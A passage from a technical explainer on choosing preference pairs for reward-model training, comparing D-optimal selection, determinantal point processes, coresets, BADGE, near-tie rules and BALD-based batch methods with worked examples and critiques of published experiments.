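Some methods drop the weights and so treat preferences as measurements with constant noise. This avoids estimating $p$, but Liu and colleagues point out that the design is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal. They simulated a reward with five features, chose 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidates, and assigned each pair to a random annotator. Using the weights made the generalized variance (the determinant of the covariance of the estimated reward weights) about 11 times smaller. The average error in the reward weights fell less, from 1.84 to 1.48, and both figures exceed the length of the true reward weight vector, 1.12. The estimates were still inaccurate despite the smaller determinant, though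 a reward model can have the wrong scale and still rank responses correctly.

The benefit of weighting didn't clearly carry over to language-model features. Liu and colleagues also ran both rules on 3,072 features from Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from 2024, with 5,000 labels. They tested the resulting reward models on nine chat and coding benchmarks at two batch sizes. The unweighted rule gave higher accuracy in 11 of the 18 comparisons. A likely reason is that the weights depend on the model's estimates of $p$, which are poor with fewer than two labels per feature. An overconfident model gives low weights to pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

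### Filling a batch one pair at a time

When the developer chooses a batch instead of one pair, the novelty score alone doesn't prevent redundancy. In an unweighted example without C, the candidates are A, B and an exact copy of B, such as a correct and a wrong answer to the question about replacing eggs. A scores 0.8, and B and its copy each score 1. Ranking the candidates once for a batch of two selects B and its copy, and the information matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(5,3)$, with determinant 15.

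Greedy selection updates $V$ after each choice. It doesn't have to wait for the labels, because the information matrix doesn't contain them. It takes B first, so $V$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(5,2)$. The copy now scores 0.5 and A still scores 0.8, so it takes A next, and $V$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(9,2)$, with determinant 18. With the $p(1-p)$ weights, the update uses the latest estimates of $p$, which stay fixed until the model is retrained.

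Greedy selection doesn't always find the best batch. For example, suppose $V = \mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and we choose two pairs from the candidates (1, 1), (1.3, 0) and (0, 1.3). Greedy selection takes (1, 1) first because it scores 2 and the others score 1.69, and it ends with a determinant of 6.38. Choosing the other two pairs would give 7.24.

Greedy selection always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in log-determinant, and in the example above it achieves 94%. Each pair adds $\log(1+s(z))$, and this gain can only shrink as the method adds other pairs to $V$. Let $f^*$ be the largest total gain that any $k$ pairs could give, and let $f$ be the gain so far. Adding the best $k$ pairs to the current batch would bring the total to at least $f^*$, so at least one of them must add $(f^*-f)/k$ or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$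 of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of it remains, which is always below $1/e$, or about 37%.

This compares the greedy batch with other batches under the same features and estimates of $p$. It doesn't measure how much better the resulting reward model will be than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. When the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, the log-determinant gain is also proportional to the information gain that BALD, a Bayesian selection method, seeks to maximize. Shen and colleagues replace the greedy loop with a first-order approximation that takes less compute.

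Liu and colleagues have some evidence on how much is lost by ranking candidates only once per batch. Their full method chooses both the pair and the annotator, and its batch version takes the top-ranked combinations. As the batch grew from 1 to 50 to 100, the generalized variance rose from 5.6 to 7.6 to 9.4 (in units of $10^{-11}$), while the time for one run fell from 1,001 to 28 to 18 seconds. The average error rose by only 8%. But with randomly assigned annotators, the generalized variance fell from 41.0 to 20.7 to 16.4, so the simulation doesn't establish that larger batches are always worse. It also didn't test a batch rule that updates $V$ after each choice.

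### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. It is defined by a matrix $L$ with one row and one column per candidate. The probability of selecting a set $S$ is proportional to $\det L_S$, the determinant of the submatrix of $L$ containing only the rows and columns for items in $S$.

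D-optimal selection is a special case, with $L_{ij} = z_i^\top V^{-1} z_j$ plus 1 on each diagonal entry. Adding a batch $S$ then multiplies $\det V$ by $\det L_S$, so the most probable batch is the D-optimal one. For B and its copy, $L_S$ is $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$, with determinant 3, so $\det V$ rises from 5 to 15. For A and B, $L_S$ is $\begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$, with determinant 3.6, so $\det V$ rises from 5 to 18.

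Other choices of $L$ let a developer define usefulness and similarity separately. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, did this for robots. Their annotators compare two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and the reward is linear in a few hand-designed features such as speed or distance to an obstacle. Each comparison again has a difference vector. Their method works as follows:

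1. Generate 500,000 candidate comparisons from random actions.
2. Draw 1,000 reward weight vectors that fit the answers so far. Use them to calculate each comparison's score $q_i$, the expected information its answer would give about the weights, and keep the 200 highest.
3. Calculate the similarity $S_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ for every two comparisons, and set $L_{ij} = q_i S_{ij} q_j$.
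4. Build a batch of ten by repeatedly adding the comparison that raises the determinant most.
5. Collect the answers and update the distribution over weights.

For a batch of two, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2(1 - S_{12}^2)$. Two near-duplicates with usefulness scores of 1 and a similarity of 0.99 give a determinant of 0.02. Replacing one of them with a comparison that scores 0.6 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises it to 0.36. A large difference in usefulness can still outweigh similarity, and the developer controls the balance by raising the scores to a power.

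Bıyık and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks (a robot arm, a car, a machine that tosses an object, a lunar lander and a swimming robot). For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated users who answered without error. They compared methods by how closely the estimated weights aligned with the true ones over the course of 60 answers (90 for the lander). The DPP did significantly better than every other batch method on four tasks. On the lander, successive elimination did best. It repeatedly finds the two most similar comparisons and discards the less informative one. Ranking once came last overall, behind methods that group the comparisons into clusters and take a central one from each.

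This is good evidence that variety within a batch matters, but the conditions were favourable. The users made no mistakes, and the rewards used three to six features that were known to be the right ones. Step 3 can also count the same contrast, shown in opposite orders, as two very different comparisons, because swapping the two options turns $z$ into $-z$. Measuring the distance between outer products instead would fix this.

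Finding the most probable batch is hard in general. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) give guarantees for the determinant itself, which are much weaker than the 63% guarantee for the log-determinant. For a batch of size $k$, the greedy result can fall short of the maximum by a factor that grows roughly like a power of $k^k$. Their own algorithm, which first solves a smoother version of the problem, reduces the factor to $e^k$, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. These are worst cases, and the researchers found greedy selection competitive in practice. They also show how to condition the process on earlier batches, so that new choices differ from old ones as well as from each other.

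### Covering the pool with coresets

A coreset is a small subset that can stand in for the whole pool in training. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a version for image classifiers that uses no uncertainty scores at all. They choose examples so that every point in the pool lies close to a labelled one. With $\Delta$ for distance in feature space, the aim is to choose a batch that minimizes

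$$\delta = \max_{i \in \text{pool}} \; \min_{j \in \text{labelled}} \Delta(x_i, x_j),$$

the covering radius. The common greedy method calculates each candidate's distance to its nearest labelled point, takes the candidate with the largest distance, updates the distances, and repeats.

Sener and Savarese justify this with a bound. If the loss and the label probabilities change only gradually across the space, and the model has zero loss on every labelled example, then with high probability its average loss over the pool is at most a constant times the radius $\delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, so labelling another example lowers the bound only if it reduces the radius.

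That makes sense for images of cats and dogs, but much less for preferences. In the running example, a pair with vector (0, 1) already has a label, so B lies at distance zero and the greedy method would ignore it. B still scores 1 under the information matrix, because a single noisy label leaves a lot of doubt about how much people value correctness. A lies one unit from the nearest labelled pair, so the greedy method treats it as new, although under a linear reward it only repeats the politeness contrast at twice the strength. The zero-loss assumption doesn't suit preferences either, because where annotators disagree on a quarter or more of the pairs, a model that matches every label has fitted their noise.

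### Clustering gradients with BADGE

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, introduced BADGE, which combines uncertainty and variety in one vector. They designed it for classifiers, but a preference label is a choice between two classes, so the steps carry over to pairs:

1. For each candidate, assume that the annotator will choose the response that the current model prefers.
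2. Compute the gradient of the loss under that assumption, for the final layer only. With a linear head its length is $(1-p_{\max})\lVert z\rVert$, where $p_{\max}$ is the predicted probability of the preferred response.
3. Choose a first candidate. Then draw each further one at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest gradient already in the batch. This is the seeding step of k-means++, a clustering algorithm.
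4. Label the batch, retrain and repeat.

The assumed label gives the shorter of the two possible gradients, so the gradient's length is a cautious estimate of how much the real label would change the model. The gradient is short when the model's prediction is confident. It also points in the same direction whichever response comes first, so BADGE avoids the problem with swapped options.

With the earlier probabilities of 50% for A and 60% for B, the gradients are (1, 0) for A and (0, 0.4) for both B and its copy, up to a shared sign. If A comes first, B and the copy are equally likely to come next. Once the method draws one of them, the other is at distance zero and cannot be drawn. But BADGE has no equivalent of $V$, so the five existing politeness labels can discourage it from taking a sixth only through their effect on the model's predictions.

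Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with six alternatives on seven image and tabular datasets, using several networks and batches of 100 to 10,000. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative in each setting. Replacing its random draws with a DPP over the same gradients gave almost identical accuracy but took far longer. Variety often helped more in early rounds and uncertainty more in later ones. This fits the information matrix, because most directions are unmeasured at first and the differences in $p(1-p)$ matter more later.

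### When training changes the features

The theory behind the information matrix assumes that the features are fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that choosing pairs one at a time by their weighted rule eventually gives the smallest possible generalized variance, but their proof also assumes that the true reward is linear in those features.

Even with fixed features, the determinant of $V$ can be zero at the size of real models, because 2,000 labels on 4,096 features leave at least 2,096 directions with no information. The usual fix is to add $\lambda I$ to $V$, which corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are small. But this makes the result depend on the units of the features, which the determinant alone had avoided. In the earlier example, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, the method chose the very short facts vector only after 10,000 manners labels. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it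 would choose it after one. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the method treats small differences in the features as signal or noise, and we can't tell from the unlabelled pairs which they are.

When training also changes the lower layers, a matrix built from last-layer vectors leaves out all uncertainty about those layers. A direction can look well measured only because the current network merges two contrasts in it. The 63% guarantee still holds within a batch, where the features stay fixed, but it doesn't extend across rounds, because each retraining changes the matrix that the method is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing $z$ with the gradient feature $g$ and using approximations to keep the matrix manageable, but they leave the theory for this case open. In a five-parameter simulation where one feature depended on a weight in training, their original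 method still had a far lower generalized variance than random selection, but this result may not carry over to a network with billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues write in a later survey that the quality of such local approximations for deep reward models hasn't been fully studied.

In experiments with image and tabular classifiers, Ash and colleagues found that coreset selection on last-layer features often did worse than random selection on complex data unless the network was convolutional, an architecture well suited to images. They attribute this to features that had not become meaningful. The method spread its labels evenly over a space in which distance had little relation to the task, while a random batch at least represented the data.

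## Choosing pairs from the reward model's last layer

A reward model for text can start with better features than Ash and colleagues' classifiers had, because they come from a pretrained language model. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested whether D-optimal selection works with such features. The paper is the version of *Reviving The Classics* published at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

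The small network trained on stored embeddings has 64 units in each of its three hidden layers, so each difference vector has 64 features. A single batch of 125 labels gives about two labels per feature, a higher ratio than Liu and colleagues had in their Gemma tests after 5,000 labels.

### The eight rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a batch:

| Rule | What it looks for |
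|---|---|
| D-opt | A batch whose weighted information matrix has a large determinant |
| Past-aware D-opt | The same, after adding the information from earlier labels |
| det(XtX) | The same as D-opt, without the $p(1-p)$ weights |
| Entropy | Predictions closest to 50% |
| Maxdiff | The largest predicted reward gaps |
| Coreset | A subset that would give nearly the same fitted model as the whole pool |
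| BatchBALD | A batch whose labels would reveal most about the parameters of a Bayesian model |
| Random | Nothing in particular |

The coreset rule comes from work on Bayesian logistic regression and differs from Sener and Savarese's method of covering the pool. Two of the other rules are useful controls for D-opt: det(XtX), which uses the difference vectors but not the predictions, and Entropy, which does the reverse.

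Shen and colleagues first tested the rules on a problem small enough to plot, in which each item was a point in the plane and the true reward had two peaks. In each of four rounds, the rules chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points. Entropy paired points with similar rewards, and Maxdiff paired extreme points with many others. D-opt chose varied points, but it often compared many of them with the same one, which the researchers call an anchoring point.

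### The language-model experiments

The main experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B, open-weight models from 2024. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with 40,000 prompts and ten responses to each for training. In every round, the researchers drew 500 prompts. Ten responses make 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 pairs, and they kept a random 20,000 of these as the pool. They then used each rule to choose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs, and retrained the network on all the labels so far.

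The labels and test scores came from a stronger, publicly available reward model, which the paper calls the golden reward model, rather than from people. The tests used 2,000 further prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was the rank correlation between the trained network's ordering of the 500 responses and the golden model's ordering. The other was best-of-500 reward, which is the golden model's score for the response the trained network ranked highest. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

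D-opt and past-aware D-opt did better than the other rules on both datasets, and their results varied less between seeds. The preprint plots these results as learning curves and gives no table of scores, so the size of the lead is hard to state. D-opt's lead over Entropy suggests that the difference vectors matter, and its lead over det(XtX) suggests that the weights do too.

The second finding seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' tests on Gemma features, where the unweighted rule won more often than it lost. The number of features probably explains much of the difference, since a model can estimate the weights far better with 64 features than with 3,072. The golden model also scores every response with one fixed function, which makes its preferences easier to estimate than those of annotators who disagree.

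BatchBALD has nearly the same goal as past-aware D-opt but performed worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that a full Bayesian treatment adds uncertainty about the lower layers' parameters, while their method fits those layers to the data and treats them as known. This may make selection more stable, though it ignores that uncertainty. Doubling the prompts per round to 1,000, or the hidden units to 128, made little difference to any rule.

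Both D-optimal rules improved with smaller batches on all three base models. Smaller batches let the network retrain more often, which keeps its predictions fresher, but they also bring in more prompts. Eight batches of 125 draw on 4,000 prompts, while one batch of 1,000 draws on 500. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. But if the extra prompts were the main cause, the other rules should have improved too, and Shen and colleagues saw no clear trend for those.

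### Comparing answers to different prompts

The researchers repeated the experiment with cross-prompt comparisons. The 5,000 responses in a round form about 12.5 million distinct pairs (the paper's figure of 25 million counts each pair in both orders), and the pool was again a random 20,000 of them. Most rules needed fewer labels to reach the same quality. Entropy improved the most, but the two D-optimal rules still performed best.

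Entropy probably gains because near-ties are more informative when the two answers come from different prompts. Under one prompt, a prediction near 50% often comes from two nearly identical answers, which teach the model little. Under different prompts, an answer about routers and one about cakes can have equal predicted rewards and still differ in many features. Each cross-prompt label also involves two prompts, which might explain part of the improvement under every rule.

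People may not be able to provide such labels reliably, because an annotator would have to judge whether a set of router instructions is better than a suggestion for replacing eggs. The golden model can always produce a label because it scores every response. But if it was trained on comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually are, its training did not set the level of its scores for one prompt relative to another, so some of its cross-prompt labels reflect arbitrary differences in level. Shen and colleagues argue that cross-prompt labels make sense if one scalar reward underlies all judgements and changes smoothly from prompt to prompt. They acknowledge that it may change abruptly, in which case a label about one prompt would teach the model little about another.

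### What the first-order shortcut selects

The D-opt rule asks for the batch with the largest determinant, and there are far too many possible batches to check. Shen and colleagues replace the search with a calculation on the whole pool. Give each candidate a number $\alpha_i$, equal to 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if it isn't. The determinant is then

$$S(\alpha) = \det\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top\Big).$$

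They let each $\alpha_i$ take any value, start from the point where all of them are 1, and approximate $S$ by a straight line. With $M$ for the information matrix of the entire pool, the slope for candidate $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha=1} = \det(M)\; p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^\top M^{-1} z_i.$$

The factor $\det(M)$ is the same for every candidate, so the pairs with the largest slopes are those with the highest weighted novelty scores, where novelty is relative to the pool. Statisticians call this weighted score leverage. The candidates' leverages add up to the number of features, so in a pool of 20,000 pairs with 64 features the average is 0.0032.

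A straight-line approximation is accurate near its starting point, which here is a batch containing all 20,000 candidates. The method uses it to decide which 125 or 1,000 to keep. The approximation accurately estimates how much the determinant would fall if the developer dropped a single pair, but it is much less informative about the determinant of a batch that leaves out at least 95% of the pool.

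The calculation also scores each pair on its own. Two identical candidates have the same $z$ and $p$, so they get the same score, and choosing one doesn't lower the other's score. If one ranks near the top, both go to the annotators.

In an example pool, 900 manners pairs have difference vector (1, 0) and 100 facts pairs have difference vector (0, 1), all with predictions of 50%. Each manners pair has a leverage of 1/900, and each facts pair 1/100. The table shows the results of four ways to fill a batch of 20. The determinants leave out the $p(1-p)$ weights, which are the same for every pair.

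| Way of filling the batch | Manners pairs | Facts pairs | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest leverage | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Random | about 18 | about 2 | about 36 |
| Sampling in proportion to leverage | about 10 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Greedy D-optimal | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Taking the highest scores gives a determinant of zero, the worst possible result on the criterion the scores are meant to approximate. Random selection does better. Sampling in proportion to leverage does better still, because the leverages in each of the two directions add up to 1 however many pairs share that direction. But sampling also ignores duplicates, since drawing one copy doesn't make the other less likely. Shen and colleagues mention sampling as an alternative to taking the highest scores, but don't say which method produced their results.

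Real pools are less extreme because their difference vectors vary continuously, and a batch of 125 is unlikely to miss one of 64 directions entirely. But near-duplicate pairs can still arise easily. Suppose nine of the ten responses to a prompt have similar features and the tenth is unusual. The tenth forms nine pairs with nearly the same difference vector, so if one has high leverage, they all do. This could explain the anchoring points in the plotted example. Under the greedy rule, choosing the first of the nine would lower the scores of the other eight.

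The past-aware version doesn't fix this, because it adds the earlier labels to a matrix that already contains the pool. Suppose the developer in the example has labelled 50 manners pairs and no facts pairs. The leverage of another manners pair falls from 1/900 to 1/950, about 5%. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the more usual calculation, which builds the matrix from the labelled pairs and a prior. If the prior counts as much as one label, 50 labels reduce the score of another manners pair from 1 to 1/51.

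The plain-language summary of *Active Reward Modeling* describes the aim as "a diverse set of examples". The rule favours contrasts that are rare in the pool, strong and hard to predict, and the experiments are evidence that such pairs are good ones to label when the golden model is the annotator. The experiments aren't evidence for variety within a batch, because the ranking doesn't compare the chosen pairs with each other. The advantage of small batches fits this reading, since a longer list of top-ranked pairs can contain more near-duplicates.

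The shortcut is hardly needed at this size. After each choice, the greedy rule updates 20,000 scores with 64 multiplications each, which comes to about 1.3 billion multiplications for a batch of 1,000. An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds. Shen and colleagues have released their code and embeddings, so anyone could run the greedy rule on the same pools and measure how much the near-duplicates hurt the results.

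### Favouring near-ties

D-opt selects pairs to estimate all the weights of the final layer precisely. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun instead want a model that picks the preferred response in every pair of the pool. It doesn't have to estimate how strongly people prefer that response. If the model ranks the polite router answer above the rude one with high confidence, they see no reason to measure the gap more precisely.

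Their rule uses a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap. The centre is the current estimate $\hat w^\top z$. The interval extends a distance $D(z)$ to either side, where $D(z)$ is the square root of the novelty score $z^\top H^{-1}z$, computed with the weighted information matrix $H$ of the labelled pairs, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of labels. An interval entirely above or below zero settles which response wins. For the others, Zhao and Jun calculate the remaining uncertainty,

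$$\mathrm{RU}(z) = D(z) - |\hat w^\top z|,$$

which is how much the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. The rule labels the pair with the largest value. The first term rewards poorly measured contrasts and the second penalizes predictions far from 50%.

The four invented pairs below show how this differs from the earlier rules. The last column is $p(1-p)$ times the squared width, which gives the same ranking as the weighted novelty score.

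| Pair | Estimated gap | Width $D$ | Remaining uncertainty | Weighted novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Close call | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Probable win, poorly measured | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Settled win, poorly measured | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.28 |

Entropy would select the pair of nearly identical answers. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the close call, and D-optimal selection selects the probable win. APO (active preference optimization), an earlier method, labels the pair with the widest interval. Like any rule based on width alone, it couldn't separate the last two pairs. The weighted novelty score also ranks the settled win slightly above the close call, although the winner of the settled pair is already known.

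Zhao and Jun write that D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend only on the widths of the intervals, not their locations, which is true of the unweighted versions. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes weighted D-optimality depend on location too, though less strongly than subtracting the whole gap does.

Zhao and Jun prove that taking location into account can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Take $d$ pairs that each test a separate feature, with a true gap of $\epsilon$ in the last pair and 1 in all the others, where $\epsilon$ is small. Finding the sign of a gap of $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ labels. The width rule takes turns between the pairs, so it gives every pair about as many labels as the last one needs, and its total grows like $d/\epsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling a pair once its sign is clear, so its total grows like $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs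 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the width rule needs about 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The same argument applies to weighted D-optimal selection. When every pair has its own direction, a pair labelled $t$ times has a weighted novelty score of $p(1-p)/\big(p(1-p)\,t\big) = 1/t$. The weights cancel, so the rule cycles through the pairs.

The theorem does not establish whether the last pair is worth settling. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, the true gap is 0.04, and finding the winner takes about 100 times as many labels as it would for a 60% preference. Choosing the wrong response would matter little, because the annotators are almost evenly split. Yet Zhao and Jun's goal counts that error as heavily as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one. The size of the gap also matters in reinforcement learning, because a reward model that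 ranks every pair correctly but exaggerates some gaps would push the policy too far towards the winners of those pairs.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm that works in stages, dropping pairs as their signs become clear. They prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the minimum for any method, up to a factor that depends on how lopsided the true preferences are. Their confidence interval assumes that the pairs were chosen without looking at the labels, so the algorithm finishes by collecting new labels for every pair it chose. The simpler rule skips this step, but has a proof only for the example above.

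### How the two sets of experiments compare

Zhao and Jun tried the simpler rule on real preferences. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with the original human labels, embeddings from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and a single linear layer as the reward model. They selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their rule had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, ahead of random selection, APO, D-optimal selection, choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50%, and a rule that goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first unsettled one. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly. Choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50% started slowly but nearly caught up with their rule by the end.

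They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule beat all five alternatives for both judges at all three label budgets, but the lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals included zero. They report each lead as a percentage of what the alternative gained over a randomly chosen response. If an alternative gained 0.50 points and theirs gained 0.55, the improvement is 10%. This measure makes leads over weak alternatives look larger, because the denominator is small.

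Both papers conclude that a pair should be poorly measured and hard to predict, and that neither property is enough alone. Zhao and Jun's synthetic test shows what can go wrong when pairs are chosen only for being hard to predict. They built 100 pairs with 15 features, in which 40 hard pairs had small gaps and shared one direction (apart from their component along the true reward). As in the politeness problem, the rule that chose predictions nearest 50% kept labelling the same contrast. It barely measured most other directions and settled far fewer pairs than any other method. The test allowed up to 20,000 labels on those 100 pairs, many times more than any developer would collect.

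D-optimal selection was the best rule in Shen and colleagues' experiments but stalled in Zhao and Jun's. Zhao and Jun say it stalled because it doesn't use the labels it collects, but their formula includes $p(1-p)$, which is calculated from a model fitted to those labels. If their code followed the formula, the stall needs another explanation. If the code left out $p(1-p)$, they tested the equivalent of det(XtX), which also did worse than weighted D-opt in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

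The features also differ. Shen and colleagues retrain the network in every round, so the labels change the features and can affect which pairs even an unweighted rule chooses. With Gemma 2 embeddings and a linear head, the features never change. Zhao and Jun also had noisy human labels and a goal that depends only on signs, whereas rank correlation over 500 responses depends on the whole ordering. Neither team tested the other's rule, so the evidence doesn't establish which one a developer should prefer. Zhao and Jun's rule also doesn't compare pairs with one another. Two copies of a pair have the same gap and the same width, so both would enter a batch unless the developer recalculated the widths after each choice. Zhao and Jun don't mention this step when they describe the batched version.

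### Choosing the annotator too

A developer who can choose the pair may also be able to choose who labels it. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a reliability $\beta$ for each topic and multiply the reward gap by it, so an annotator with $\beta = 0$ answers at random and one with a large $\beta$ nearly always picks the higher-reward response. With $p$ now equal to $\sigma(\beta w^\top z)$, the score for a pair and an annotator together is

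$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\; z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

They prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. For a pair with a reward gap of 2, an annotator with reliability $\beta = 1$ contributes a factor $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ of 0.105, while one with $\beta = 2$ contributes 0.071 because their answer is so predictable that it reveals less about the size of the gap. For a gap of 0.5 the order reverses, with factors of 0.24 and 0.79, so close pairs should go to the most reliable annotators.

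In the five-feature simulation, choosing the pairs reduced generalized variance far more than choosing the annotators. With one pair at a time, selecting both pairs and annotators at random gave a generalized variance of 190,035, in the units used earlier. Choosing only the annotators reduced it to 2,571, choosing only the pairs reduced it to 41, and choosing both reduced it to 5.6.

Liu and colleagues' Gemma-7B results on real text look different. They took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated the reliabilities from preference data. People had scored two to four responses to each question, and the table gives the average human score of the response the reward model preferred.

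| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both gave the best score, and Liu and colleagues report that its lead over each alternative was statistically significant. Choosing only the pairs by weighted D-optimality did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. On the nine chat and coding benchmarks, across both batch sizes, random selection was more accurate than the pairs-only method in 14 of 18 comparisons, and choosing both was more accurate than random selection in 17 of 18.

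These conditions are the least favourable to D-optimal selection, with thousands of fixed features, few labels per feature, and batches filled from a single ranking. The joint method's success also depends on reliabilities that a developer starting without labels wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues estimate them by setting every cluster's reliability to 1 on one reference topic, which assumes the clusters are equally reliable there.

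## Combining uncertainty with variety of prompts

The rules in the previous section calculate how uncertain a single reward model should be about a pair. A developer can also train several reward models on the same labels and look for pairs on which they disagree. This works for any network, but it scores each pair separately, so a batch can still fill up with near-duplicates. Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), deals with this by favouring pairs whose prompts differ from those already chosen.

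### Disagreement within an ensemble

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) scores a pair by $I(Y;\theta)$, the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition. The rule got its name in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). An exact score averages over all parameter settings, weighted by their probability given the labels, which is out of reach for a neural network. An ensemble of $K$ trained models can stand in for that average. If member $k$ gives the first response a probability $p_k$ of winning, the estimate is

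$$\hat U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k).$$

As before, a pair scores high only if the models make confident predictions that contradict one another.

Suppose four models have learned different things from the same few labels. The table gives each model's probability that the annotator prefers the first answer.

| | Router, manners | Cake, manners | Router, facts |
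|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Model 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| BALD score (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

If the developer picks the two highest-scoring pairs at once, both labels will be about politeness. Labeling the router-manners pair and retraining before choosing the second pair would lower the cake-manners pair's score.

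### Scoring the batch jointly

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) replaces the sum of separate scores with the information that all the labels in a batch would give together, $I(Y_1,\dots,Y_b;\theta)$. In the example, the separate scores of the two manners pairs add up to 1.06 bits, but together their labels give only 0.74 because the second mostly repeats the first. A manners pair and the facts pair together give 0.81 bits, so BatchBALD scores that combination higher. It builds the batch greedily, with the same 63% guarantee as greedy D-optimal selection.

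Kirsch and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They put three slightly noisy copies of each image in the pool and chose batches of ten. BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD handled the copies. On the original images, reaching 95% accuracy took a median of 200 labels with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD.

Exact joint scores take too long to compute for large batches because they require a sum over every combination of labels. A batch of 320 preference pairs has $2^{320}$ combinations, a 97-digit number. Kirsch and colleagues switch to 10,000 sampled combinations after about the first four items. Even so, choosing 500 images from a pool of 10,000 took more than eight hours in a later timing test, compared with 0.2 seconds for taking the top scores. The calculation would be shorter for preference pairs, which have two possible labels where the images had ten.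 Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, offer a faster approximation for large batches.

A small ensemble also limits what the joint score can measure. Labels can provide at most $\log_2 K$ bits about which of $K$ members is right, which is 3.3 bits for ten members. A large batch could come close to that limit long before it is full, and every remaining candidate would then appear to add almost nothing.

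### Drawing at random by score

The timing test comes from *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), which also suggests a correction that takes much less computation. Selecting the top-ranked candidates assumes that the ranking will stay the same as labels arrive, and Kirsch and colleagues show that it doesn't. They therefore draw candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. In PowerBALD, a candidate with score $s$ has a probability proportional to $s^\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ makes every candidate equally likely, and a very large $\beta$ selects the top of the ranking. SoftmaxBALD uses $e^{\beta s}$ instead, and SoftRankBALD uses only the candidate's rank. On image data, these rules were competitive with BADGE and BatchBALD and ran as fast as taking the top scores.

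Random draws make repetition less likely but don't detect it. In the earlier pool of 900 manners pairs and 100 facts pairs, with BALD scores of 0.53 and 0.28 respectively, a batch of 20 drawn with $\beta = 1$ would contain about one facts pair, because the manners pairs are both more numerous and higher-scoring. With $\beta = 8$, which Melo and colleagues later chose for PowerBALD, the batch has about a 1% chance of containing even one facts pair. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) compares power sampling with a newer batch method that uses the same underlying score. On Yelp reviews, the newer method was roughly two to three points ahead.

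### No gain over random selection in 2022

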